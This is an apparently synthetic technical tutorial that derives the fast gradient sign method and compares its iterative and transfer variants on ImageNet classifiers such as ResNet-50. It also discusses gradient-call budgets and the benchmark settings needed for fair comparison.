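# Comparing FGSM variants fairly on ImageNet classifiers

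## Adversarial examples, FGSM and what a comparison of attacks measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which alters an image in a single step by moving every pixel the same small amount, up or down, in whichever direction raises the model's error. Many later attacks build on this idea, and their inventors usually report that the new attack beats the old ones. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) traces many of these reported improvements to test conditions, because the inventors of each attack chose their own models, code, settings and amount of computation.

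### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, computes a score for each class on a fixed list, and predicts the class with the highest score. The standard test bed is ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest based on this collection, which began in 2010. The 2012 classification set has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images.

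He, Zhang and colleagues introduced ResNet-50, the model that appears most often in the comparisons below, in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). It has 50 layers, and "shortcut connections" add the input of each small block of layers to the block's output, so the block only has to learn a correction. They found that this made very deep networks much easier to train. PyTorch's *resnet50*, the copy most people download, has 25,557,032 parameters and takes a 224×224-pixel crop.

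Training such a model requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on a given image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows as the probability falls. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, each giving how fast the loss rises as one quantity, such as a weight or a pixel value, increases. Training uses the slopes for the weights to adjust the weights and lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the slopes for the pixels to change the image and raise the loss.

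Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found the change by maximizing the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

"Hardly perceptible" is too vague to measure, so researchers state a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

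An attack can be untargeted or targeted. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses C(x) for the classifier's prediction and y for the true class. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x_adv) ≠ y, and a targeted attack succeeds only if C(x_adv) equals a class the attacker chose beforehand. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 wrong classes, some of them very close to the true one (such as another breed of terrier), while a targeted attack must produce one specific class, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

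Nearly all work on FGSM defines the attacker's capability by the ℓ∞ limit, which means that no pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation size. Ordinary images store each pixel's three colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so ε = 4/255 allows each value to change by at most four levels. Carlini and colleagues concede that this is a highly limited picture of real threats, since a real attacker may rotate the image or cover part of it. They defend it as precise enough for principled work, and they think a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. Withstanding small changes does not, however, show that a model would withstand those attacks.

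### The formula and its derivation

For an image x with true class y and a loss L, FGSM computes

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the pixels and sign turns each slope into +1, −1 or, if the slope is exactly zero, 0. Code normally clips the result afterwards so that every value remains a legal pixel value.

The formula follows from one assumption, that the loss is linear near x. Write g for the gradient at x and η for the change to the image. Then

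L(x + η) = L(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

and the attacker wants the largest possible sum with every ηᵢ between −ε and +ε. Because the limit applies to each pixel value separately, the attacker can maximize each term without regard to the others. The term gᵢηᵢ is largest at ηᵢ = +ε if gᵢ is positive and at ηᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative, which is to say at ε · sign(gᵢ). The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, and no other change within the limit can do better. This is also why FGSM throws away the sizes of the slopes. A pixel with a feeble slope still helps a little, and using its full allowance takes nothing from the other pixels. If the limit applied to the total Euclidean length of the change instead, the best step would follow the gradient itself.

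Small changes add up because images have so many inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues calculate this effect for a linear score, the sum of each input times a weight. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the best attack shifts the score by ε·m·n. A 224×224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. If m = 0.001, pixel values range from 0 to 1, and ε = 4/255, the shift is 150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 2.4, although no value moves by more than four levels out of 255. In a two-class model that passes the score through a logistic function, this shift is enough to lower a prediction's confidence from 90% to about 46%.

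Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If every weight has magnitude 0.001 and each input independently moves by +ε or −ε with equal probability, the typical shift is about 0.006, nearly 400 times smaller than the adversarial shift. The adversarial change does damage because its signs match those of the slopes.

For logistic regression, the linear assumption doesn't weaken the attack, so FGSM makes the most damaging change possible within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. This is a large change to the pixels, but the images are nearly black and white and stay readable. They also used FGSM with ε = 0.007 to change how GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, classified a photograph of a panda.

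FGSM treats the network as linear around the image, but deep networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) measured how badly this assumption fails. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at edges, and the paper introduced a way to find every piece that a straight line crosses. If the assumption held, an image and its FGSM version would lie in the same piece. On small networks for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image sets, the line between them crossed many pieces, typically more than a line of equal length in a random direction. The gradient at the original image differed from the gradients along the line by more than 250% on average. That figure reflects both the sizes and the signs of the gradient's components, while FGSM uses only the signs, which may be why the attack works as well as it does. The single step still only approximates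 the best attack on a deep network, and iterative variants aim to improve on it by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the gradient at each.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found up to five times fewer pieces in networks that had been trained on adversarial examples to resist them (adversarial training). If the same is true of large ImageNet models, the gap between single-step FGSM and its iterative variants should be smaller on adversarially trained models than on ordinary ones, and the size of the gap between two attacks will depend on which model the experimenter chooses.

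### White-box attacks, transfer attacks and cost

The remaining part of the threat model is what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model and uses its gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on one model, the surrogate, and uses it against another, the victim, whose gradients the attacker cannot access. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses ResNet-50 as the surrogate unless otherwise stated, and scores each attack by its success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the victim misclassifies.

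The linear picture offers a reason why adversarial examples transfer between models. If h is the victim's gradient and g the surrogate's, an FGSM step changes the victim's loss by roughly ε times the sum of hᵢ · sign(gᵢ). That sum is positive when the two gradients have the same sign at enough of the pixels that most affect the victim's loss. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that this happens because networks trained on the same task come to resemble the same linear classifier. To test this, they made adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to two shallow models. On images that both the deep network and the shallow model misclassified, a linear softmax classifier chose the deep network's wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which is markedly non-linear. They claimed only a partial explanation, and these results give it decent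 support.

The best step against the surrogate may not be the best against the victim. An attack can outperform others in white-box tests but fall behind them in transfer tests, as Wang and colleagues report for plain iterative FGSM, so anyone ranking attacks has to state which setting the ranking comes from.

Attacks also differ in how much computation they need, measured here in gradient calls. A gradient call is one forward pass through the model, which computes the loss, and one backward pass, which computes its gradient, for one image. FGSM needs one gradient call and a plain ten-step variant needs ten. Some authors count the passes separately, so the limit of 2,000 passes set by Cinà and colleagues equals 1,000 gradient calls for an attack that makes one forward and one backward pass per step. Counting steps is less reliable because some attacks restart several times or search for their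 own settings within a step, and running time depends on the hardware.

### Three kinds of comparison

People say that they are "comparing attacks" when they are doing one of three different things, and each needs different controls.

| Comparison | What must stay the same | What a difference can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Two algorithms | Model weights, preprocessing, images, goal, ε, gradient calls, effort spent on tuning, quality of the code | One update rule finds more adversarial examples |
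| Two implementations of one algorithm | Model weights, preprocessing, images, goal, ε, and every internal setting: loss, step size, number of steps, restarts, random seed | A bug, or a default that nobody noticed |
| Two models under one attack | Images, goal, ε, attack code, tuning procedure | One model is more robust, or the attack happens to work badly on it |

When comparing two algorithms, experimenters most easily neglect computation. A test of FGSM against a ten-step variant shows how much nine more gradient calls help. That may be what someone wants to know, but it does not show that the second update rule is better. Testing the update rule requires comparing the ten-step variant with another attack that also uses ten gradient calls.

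Implementations of the same attack often give different results. Cinà and colleagues ran two versions of APGD, an iterative attack that adjusts its own step size, on ImageNet models under the ℓ∞ limit. They scored each version by how close it came to the smallest successful changes found by any attack in their pool, with 100% for a perfect match. The version in the AdvLib library scored 97%, and the code from APGD's inventors scored 39.1%. The two used different loss functions by default, so anyone who compared a new attack with only one of them would have mistaken the effect of a default setting for a property of APGD. Written descriptions can also mislead. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, print the FGSM formula without the sign function. A programmer who followed it would write a different attack, in which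 ε no longer caps the change to a pixel.

Comparing two models is hard because the same attack with the same settings may not be equally strong against both. For instance, one model may have gradients that are useless to the attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby (gradient masking). Carlini and colleagues therefore reject evaluations that only run existing attacks at their default settings, and ask for attacks adapted to each defence. Since adapted attacks can't all use the same settings, the sensible compromise is to fix the procedure and the effort, such as the same search over step sizes for every model, and let the resulting settings differ. The effort also needs to be chosen carefully because, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out, a defence does not become more robust by making an attack take ten seconds instead of one.

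The order of the models can also depend on ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied ε from its usual value for ten ImageNet models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Under the ℓ∞ limit, all ten moved at least two places in the ranking.

Comparisons of attacks matter beyond the literature on attacks because people use attacks to test defences, and these tests can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. Finding an adversarial example within ε proves that one exists, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Suppose that adversarial examples exist for 700 of 1,000 images that a model classifies correctly, and that a weak attack finds them for only 400. The tester reports a robust accuracy (the share of images still classified correctly under attack) of 60%, when the true figure is 30%. Scionis and colleagues note that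 a high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that the standard evaluation cannot separate the two. Anyone who chooses a test from a ranking that puts the weaker attack first will overestimate robustness in the same way.

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2019 that most proposed defences soon turned out to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations. The year before, *Obfuscated Gradients* had demonstrated attacks on seven of them. The fault can lie in an attack's settings rather than in the choice of algorithm. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists too few iterations, unsuitable step sizes and the wrong loss function among the settings that make a defence look stronger than it is.

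FGSM requires the least computation of these attacks and is the easiest to misuse in this way. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that adversarial training cut a network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. This is a real improvement against FGSM, but it doesn't show how the network would perform against stronger attacks. More than a decade later, *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) still uses FGSM as its primary gradient-based robustness test, citing its low computational requirements, although its literature review includes the finding that projected gradient descent, a related iterative method, produces substantially stronger attacks.

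## The FGSM variants and what each one computes

FGSM variants keep its sign function and ℓ∞ limit but change where the attack starts, how many steps it takes, which images it uses to compute gradients, or how it combines those gradients. Most of these changes are independent, so researchers mix them and name the resulting attack after its components, as in SI-NI-TI-DIM.

In the formulas below, x is the original image, xₜ is the attacked image after t steps, and T is the number of steps. The step size α is the distance each pixel value moves in one step. ∇L(z) is the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the pixels, computed at the image z with the true class y. In a white-box attack, the surrogate and the victim are the same model. Clip(·) moves any out-of-range pixel value to the nearest legal value within ε of the original. Most of the papers give ε and α in levels from 0 to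 255, so their ε = 16 means 16/255.

### Repeating the step: I-FGSM

The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) starts at x₀ = x and recomputes the gradient after every small step:

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, introduced this attack as the "basic iterative method", and many libraries still call it BIM. With a single step of size ε, it is identical to FGSM.

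*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the clipping formula for a single pixel value. If the pixel starts at x and the step moves it to x′, its clipped value is min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′)). With ε = 16, a pixel that starts at 250 can end anywhere from 234 to 255.

Two I-FGSM runs at ε = 16 can differ by a factor of two in gradient calls, because papers choose α and T differently. The 2016 paper used α = 1 level and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 5 steps at ε = 4 and 20 at ε = 16, slightly more than a pixel needs to change by the full ε. Later papers on transfer mostly use T = 10 and α = ε/T, which is 1.6 levels at ε = 16.

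Setting α = ε/T also means that I-FGSM usually changes the image less than FGSM does under the same limit. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, while I-FGSM moves a pixel that far only if its gradient has the same sign at all T steps. If the sign is reversed at one of ten steps, the pixel ends up only 0.8ε from its original value.

### Starting from a random point: PGD and R+FGSM

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues proposed, is I-FGSM with a random start:

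x₀ = Clip(x + u)

where each value of u is a random number between −ε and +ε. "Projection" is another word for the clipping. The two attacks are so close that *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of an attack library, describes its BIM as PGD without the random start.

The loss can have many local maxima near an image, and the starting point determines which one the attack climbs toward. An attacker who runs PGD from several starts and keeps the best result is less likely to miss an adversarial example, but each start requires T gradient calls.

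With α = ε/T, a random start can prevent PGD from reaching the whole allowed region. A pixel that starts at −ε and moves upwards at all T steps ends at its original value, so PGD needs a larger step size or more steps than I-FGSM. Even when PGD can reach the whole region, the random start does not seem to help transfer. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) ran 100 steps of size 1/255 at ε = 8/255 and found PGD slightly weaker than I-FGSM in most cases.

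R+FGSM puts a random step in front of single-step FGSM. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*:

x′ = x + a · sign(n)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − a) · sign(∇L(x′))

Here n is Gaussian noise, and a is the part of ε used for the random step, with a < ε. Together, the two steps never move a pixel by more than ε. FGSM can be weak against adversarially trained models because their gradients can be misleading right at the original image. Taking the gradient a short distance away can avoid this problem and still needs only one gradient call.

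### Why plain iteration fits the surrogate too closely

I-FGSM is strong in white-box tests but often transfers worse than FGSM. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, explain this by comparing an attack to the training of a model. An attack adjusts pixels to fool the surrogate, much as training adjusts weights to fit the training data. The resulting image can overfit the surrogate and fail to fool the victim, just as a model can overfit its training data and fail on test data.

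An attack can underfit or overfit, just as training can. FGSM underfits because its linear assumption is too crude, and it often fails even on the surrogate. I-FGSM overfits to the surrogate. Models trained on the same task may resemble one another, but each has small irregular regions of its own. Because I-FGSM follows the surrogate's gradient at every step, it can easily end in one of these regions, where the surrogate makes a mistake but other models don't.

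To test the overfitting explanation, Dong and colleagues attacked Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, with 1 to 10 steps. I-FGSM's success against other models gradually fell as the number of steps rose, as would be expected from overfitting. But a fall would also be expected from setting α = ε/T, because more steps give each pixel more chances to reverse direction and end up changed by less than ε. Dong and colleagues also mention the larger Euclidean length of the change as another possible reason why momentum helps. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because that would require comparing attacks whose changes have the same Euclidean length as well as the same ε.

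### Adding up past gradients: MI-FGSM

The momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM), from the same paper, takes its direction from a running sum of gradients, m, which starts at zero:

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(mₜ₊₁))

The decay factor μ sets how much of the accumulated gradient carries over to each step. At μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, and at μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that transfer was best near 1, now the usual setting.

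Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Dividing by it gives every gradient the same total size before it is added to the running sum. I-FGSM doesn't need this because it uses only signs, but a running sum does because gradients differ greatly in size from step to step. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient that flows back into the network is roughly proportional to one minus the probability of the true class. If that probability falls from 99% to 1% during the attack, this factor grows about a hundredfold, and without normalization the last gradients would far outweigh the first.

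One pixel is enough to show where the two attacks part. Suppose that its value is 100, with ε = 6, T = 3, α = 2 and μ = 1. The gradients below are invented, and they are in millionths after normalization. (In a normalized gradient with 150,528 values, the average size is about 7 millionths.)

| Step | I-FGSM: gradient | I-FGSM: pixel after the step | MI-FGSM: gradient | MI-FGSM: running sum | MI-FGSM: pixel after the step |
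|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +6 | 102 | +6 | +6 | 102 |
| 2 | −2 | 100 | −2 | +4 | 104 |
| 3 | +3 | 102 | −1 | +3 | 106 |

The first step is the same in both attacks, because a sum of one gradient has the same signs as that gradient. Both attacks therefore compute their second gradient at the same image, and for this pixel it is −2. I-FGSM uses only the sign of this new gradient, so it moves the pixel back to 100. MI-FGSM uses the sign of the sum, which is still positive at 6 − 2 = 4, so it moves the pixel to 104. The two images now differ, so their third gradients differ too. I-FGSM ends at 102, having used a third of its allowance, while MI-FGSM ends at 106, having used all of it.

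With μ = 0.5 and the same gradients, the MI-FGSM sums would be 6, then 3 − 2 = 1, then 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The pixel's value would reverse direction at the third step and end at 102. A smaller μ makes the attack respond sooner to recent gradients.

Overriding the −2 helps if the dip is peculiar to the surrogate, because the victim's loss then probably keeps rising and the step to 104 improves transfer. If the victim's loss dips there too, the step does harm. Momentum relies on the assumption that a slope that persists over several steps is more likely to be common to both models than one that appears only once.

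Dong and colleagues also compared successive updates on Inception-v3 and found that they pointed in more similar directions under MI-FGSM than under I-FGSM. The formula almost guarantees this, because two successive sums share most of their terms. The measurement confirms that momentum makes the update directions more consistent, but it is weak evidence that this consistency explains why MI-FGSM examples transfer better.

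### Looking ahead: NI-FGSM

The Nesterov iterative method (NI-FGSM) borrows from an optimization method that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, move the image provisionally along the running sum and take the gradient there:

zₜ = xₜ + α · μ · mₜ

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + ∇L(zₜ) / ‖∇L(zₜ)‖₁

The image then moves by α · sign(mₜ₊₁) from xₜ, not from zₜ, and is clipped as usual. MI-FGSM would move roughly in the direction of mₜ anyway, so a gradient from further along that path can correct the sum before the image gets there. Lin and colleagues expected this to help the attack leave poor local maxima sooner. The gradient at zₜ replaces the one at xₜ, so the method adds no gradient calls.

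Taken literally, however, the formula makes almost no jump. Dividing a gradient by the sum of its absolute values makes those values add up to 1 across the whole image. At the tenth step, the running sum contains nine such gradients, so with α = 1.6 levels and 150,528 pixel values, the average jump is at most 1.6 × 9 / 150,528, or about a ten-thousandth of a level. Dividing by the *mean* absolute value instead makes the jump 150,528 times larger. The choice has no effect in MI-FGSM, because it scales the whole sum without changing the signs, but it determines whether NI-FGSM looks ahead at all.

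Lin and colleagues found that NI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM at the same number of steps, so their code presumably makes a larger jump than the printed formula specifies. The advantage may be small in practice, because Li and colleagues found only a marginal gap between the two attacks when both also used several input changes.

### Averaging over neighbours: VMI-FGSM

MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM still take only one gradient per step, so an unusual slope at a single point can distort the sum. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, correct each gradient with others from nearby images. Their attack, VMI-FGSM, computes

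vₜ = (1/N) · Σᵢ ∇L(xₜ₋₁ + rᵢ) − ∇L(xₜ₋₁)

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + (∇L(xₜ) + vₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ) + vₜ‖₁

and then steps by α · sign(mₜ₊₁). At the first step v is zero. Each rᵢ is random noise, with every value between −βε and +βε. The usual settings are N = 20 samples and β = 1.5, so at ε = 16 the neighbours differ from the current image by up to 24 levels per pixel. They may lie outside the allowed region because the attack uses them only to compute gradients.

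Wang and He call v the "gradient variance", although it is not a variance in the statistical sense. It is the difference between the average gradient around a point and the gradient at that point. Rearranging the terms makes its role clearer:

∇L(xₜ) + vₜ = (average gradient around xₜ₋₁) + (∇L(xₜ) − ∇L(xₜ₋₁))

The attack follows the average gradient over the previous neighbourhood, plus the change in the gradient since then. The averaging is meant to remove features of the surrogate's loss that exist at one point but not around it. In the comparison with training, the attack overfits to these features.

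The 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues gives a rule that computes v from the current image, which makes it slightly different from the one Wang and He published. The gradient ∇L(xₜ) then cancels, leaving only the average over the neighbours. This is also a reasonable attack.

Wang and He report that transfer improved considerably up to N = 20 and only slowly after that. Their β matters more than N. Even β = 0.2 gave a clear gain over MI-FGSM, but the best value depended on the victim model. Transfer to ordinary models peaked at β = 1.5, while transfer to adversarially trained models was still rising at that value.

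### Changing the input: DI, TI, SI and Admix

Four other variants change only the gradient that goes into the update rule. This gradient, written gₜ, replaces ∇L(xₜ) in I-FGSM, MI-FGSM or any of the other iterative attacks. In the formulas below, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels of xₜ itself, so the transformation acts as an extra first layer of the surrogate.

This idea also comes from training, where developers often use cropped, resized or shifted copies of their images so that a model does not depend on accidental details. An attacker can likewise compute gradients on altered copies of an image so that the adversarial change does not depend on exactly how the surrogate processes one particular image.

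**Diverse inputs (DI).** Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, use

gₜ = ∇ₓL(D(xₜ))

where D leaves the image alone with probability 1 − p. With probability p, it resizes the image at random and pads it with zeros in a random position. They set p = 0.5. Their images were 299 pixels wide, and D resized them to a width between 299 and 329 before padding them to 330. These numbers suit Inception networks, and anyone using a 224-pixel ResNet-50 has to choose new ones. Keeping the same proportion would mean padding to about 247 pixels.

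Random resizing and padding had already served as a defence, because many adversarial examples stop working after such changes. Xie and colleagues reasoned that an example that still works after them should depend less on the surrogate. They also tried rotation and flipping, but resizing and padding gave the best transfer. At p = 1 the attack never uses the unaltered image, which tends to improve transfer further but weakens the attack on the surrogate.

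DI draws only one random version of the image per step, so it needs no more gradient calls than I-FGSM. Momentum suits DI because MI-FGSM adds up the gradients from all the draws so far, while each I-FGSM step depends on a single draw. "DI" in a results table can mean DI combined with either I-FGSM or MI-FGSM. Xie and colleagues tested both, while Wang and colleagues use MI-FGSM as the default base for attacks of this kind.

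**Translation invariance (TI).** Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* that defended models base their predictions on different regions of an image than ordinary models do. An adversarial change closely tied to the regions the surrogate uses will often miss the regions the victim uses. The TI attack therefore increases the weighted sum of the losses over all copies of the image shifted by up to k pixels in each direction. This takes (2k + 1)² gradients per step, or 441 for k = 10.

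To avoid this cost, they assume that the gradient at a slightly shifted image is about the same as the gradient at the original. The sum then consists of shifted copies of one gradient, and adding up weighted, shifted copies of a grid of numbers is the same as smoothing it with a kernel W:

gₜ = W ∗ ∇L(xₜ)

Here ∗ stands for convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. TI therefore needs only one gradient call per step. Other papers commonly use a 7×7 Gaussian kernel, which corresponds to shifts of up to three pixels. The original description of the Gaussian kernel is inconsistent. It gives the standard deviation as k/√3 so that the radius is three standard deviations, but that would require k/3. For a 7×7 kernel, the standard deviation would be 1.73 pixels with the first formula and 1 pixel with the second.

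The assumption behind the shortcut also supports it less well than the attack's name suggests. If a model were exactly translation-invariant, shifting the picture would shift the gradient by the same amount. Shifting the gradient back would then return the original, with no smoothing. The kernel is better understood as a way to make neighbouring pixels change together. In their benchmark, Li and colleagues shifted the input itself because they found this more effective than smoothing the gradient.

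**Scale invariance (SI).** Lin and colleagues average the gradients over copies with smaller pixel values:

gₜ = (1/5) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(xₜ / 2ⁱ), for i = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4

"Scale" here refers to the pixel values, not the image size. The copies get darker if the code stores pixels from 0 to 1, and fade towards grey if it stores them from −1 to 1.

Lin and colleagues call the idea model augmentation. Attacking several surrogates at once improves transfer, but training them takes a lot of compute. If a transformation barely changes the loss, applying it to the surrogate's input gives a model that can serve as another surrogate. Lin and colleagues measured the average loss of four networks on 1,000 images and found it stable for scales from 0.1 to 1.3. The fifth copy has a scale of 1/16, or about 0.06, which is below the lowest scale they tested.

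SI can help only because the scaled copies have similar losses but different gradients. If scaling left the loss exactly unchanged for every image, all five gradients would be identical and averaging them would achieve nothing. Lin and colleagues did not know why scaling changes the loss so little, but suggested that batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network, may be responsible.

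**Admix.** Wang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Admix*, add a faint second picture to each copy:

gₜ = (1/15) · Σₓ′ Σᵢ ∇ₓL((xₜ + η · x′) / 2ⁱ)

At every step, Admix picks three new images x′ at random from other classes and makes five scaled copies of each mixture, which gives 15 gradients. The strength η is 0.2, and at η = 0 Admix is the same as SI. The mixing is meant to add features of other classes, since the attack is meant to push the image into one of them.

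The faintness of the second picture is important. *Mixup*, a common training method, treats two images equally and blends both the images and their labels. When Wang, He and colleagues used it in an attack on Inception-v3, success on that surrogate dropped from 100% to 71.8%, with little gain in transfer. They suggest that the second image contributed too much to the gradient, and that the mixed label added a gradient for the wrong class. Admix keeps the true class of x as the only label.

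### Where the family has gone: many gradients per step

Many recent attacks follow VMI-FGSM in sampling a neighbourhood at each step, usually to find a "flat" maximum, an image whose loss stays high when the image changes a little. The victim's loss differs somewhat from the surrogate's, so a broad plateau on the surrogate probably exists on the victim too, but a narrow peak may not.

Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, argue that purely random neighbours lead to flat regions where the loss is too low. Their attack, GGS, uses each sampled gradient to choose the next sample:

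gᵢ = ∇L(xₜ + |pᵢ| · sign(gᵢ₋₁)), for i = 1, …, 20

The size of each pixel's move, |pᵢ|, is random and at most 2ε. The move's direction comes from the sign of the previous sample's gradient, except for the first sample, where it is random. After 20 samples, the attack sums the gradients, normalizes the total, adds it to MI-FGSM's running sum and takes one step.

Using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Niu and colleagues changed only how the samples were chosen. Average success on eight other models was 63.7% with random samples and 79.9% with GGS, so the gain did not come from extra gradient calls. Success was only 58.8% when the sum of the earlier gradients set the direction instead of the latest gradient alone. They attribute this to bad early samples influencing all the later ones. A practical drawback of GGS is that each sample has to wait for the one before, whereas a graphics processor can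 handle the 20 neighbours in VMI-FGSM together because they are independent.

Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, sample in another way. Let δ be the adversarial change, so that the attacked image is x + δ. Their method, LI-Boost, keeps the picture x where it is and shifts only δ:

g = (1/N) · Σₙ ∇L(x + shiftₙ(δ)), with each gradient taken with respect to δ

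Each shift moves only the adversarial change, by a random number of pixels up to k in each direction, whereas TI shifts the picture and the change together. Liu and Wang had observed that an adversarial change often stops fooling even the surrogate when shifted by a few pixels. They defined local invariance as the share of such shifts at which the change still fools the surrogate, and found that attacks with higher local invariance tended to transfer better.

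That is a correlation between attacks that differ in many other ways. Liu and Wang then optimized MI-FGSM directly for local invariance, and transfer rose as they increased k. But covering every shift takes 9 gradients per step at k = 1 and 169 at k = 6, so the attacks with larger k also used far more computation. LI-Boost samples the shifts at random to reduce this computation.

### Gradient calls per image

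The counts in the table follow from the published algorithms with every attack set to 10 steps, but not every original experiment used 10. Xie and colleagues kept the 2016 rule for the number of steps, which gives 18 or 19 at their ε of 15, depending on rounding. Lin and colleagues state T = 16 with α = 1.6 at ε = 16, although their own rule α = ε/T gives α = 1. The value 1.6 fits T = 10, which is also the setting in the paper they say they follow. If they did run 16 steps, SI needed 80 gradient calls instead of 50.

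VMI-FGSM computes one gradient at the current image and 20 at its neighbours in each step, for a total of 210 over 10 steps. The neighbour gradients from the final step don't affect the result, so a program that skips them computes only 190.

Combining attacks multiplies the number of gradient calls. If every gradient in VMI-FGSM becomes an average over the five copies of SI, the total is 5 × 210 = 1,050 calls. Attacks can also need fewer calls than the original papers imply. Li and colleagues use a single altered copy per step for SI and Admix, so each needs only one gradient call per step.

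| Attack | Gradient calls per step | Gradient calls per image at 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, R+FGSM | 1 | 1 (these attacks have only one gradient step) |
| I-FGSM (BIM) | 1 | 10 |
| PGD | 1 | 10 for each random start |
| MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM | 1 | 10 |
| DI | 1 | 10 |
| TI with a smoothing kernel | 1 | 10 |
| TI with all shifts of up to 3 pixels | 49 | 490 |
| SI with 5 copies | 5 | 50 |
| Admix with 3 images and 5 copies of each | 15 | 150 |
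| GGS with 20 samples | 20 | 200 |
| VMI-FGSM with 20 samples | 21 | 210 |

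## Choosing the images, model weights, preprocessing and perturbation size

The ranking of two attacks that use the same number of gradient calls can still reverse when the experimenter changes the images, the ResNet-50 weights or ε. Reasonable choices of these settings can differ widely. Li and colleagues built TA-Bench in 2023, and Wang and colleagues published results from their TransferAttack library in February 2026. Both benchmarks use ImageNet and cover many of the same transfer attacks, but they share few settings.

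| | TA-Bench | TransferAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 5,000 validation images that all ten victims classify correctly | 1,000 images from a widely used ImageNet-compatible set |
| ε | 8/255 | 16/255 |
| Steps | 100 steps of 1/255 | 10 steps of 1.6/255 |
| Surrogates | Ten models in turn | ResNet-50 unless otherwise stated |
| Victims | The other nine models, plus 15 more in a second test | Seven other ordinary models and five defences |
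| Reported result | Victims' accuracy | Attack success rate |

### What each design favours

If every victim classifies an image correctly before the attack, any later error must come from the attack. But keeping only such images removes the harder ones, which are probably the easiest to attack, so success rates come out lower than on an unfiltered set. The weakest model largely determines how many images remain. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, applied the rule to seven models, including the old and inaccurate AlexNet, and kept only 19,025 of the 50,000 validation images. Adding one weak victim can therefore change the test images for all the others. Experimenters should fix the list of images before running any attack and publish the file names, as Li and colleagues do. Using 5,000 images instead of 1,000 also cuts chance variation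 by more than half.

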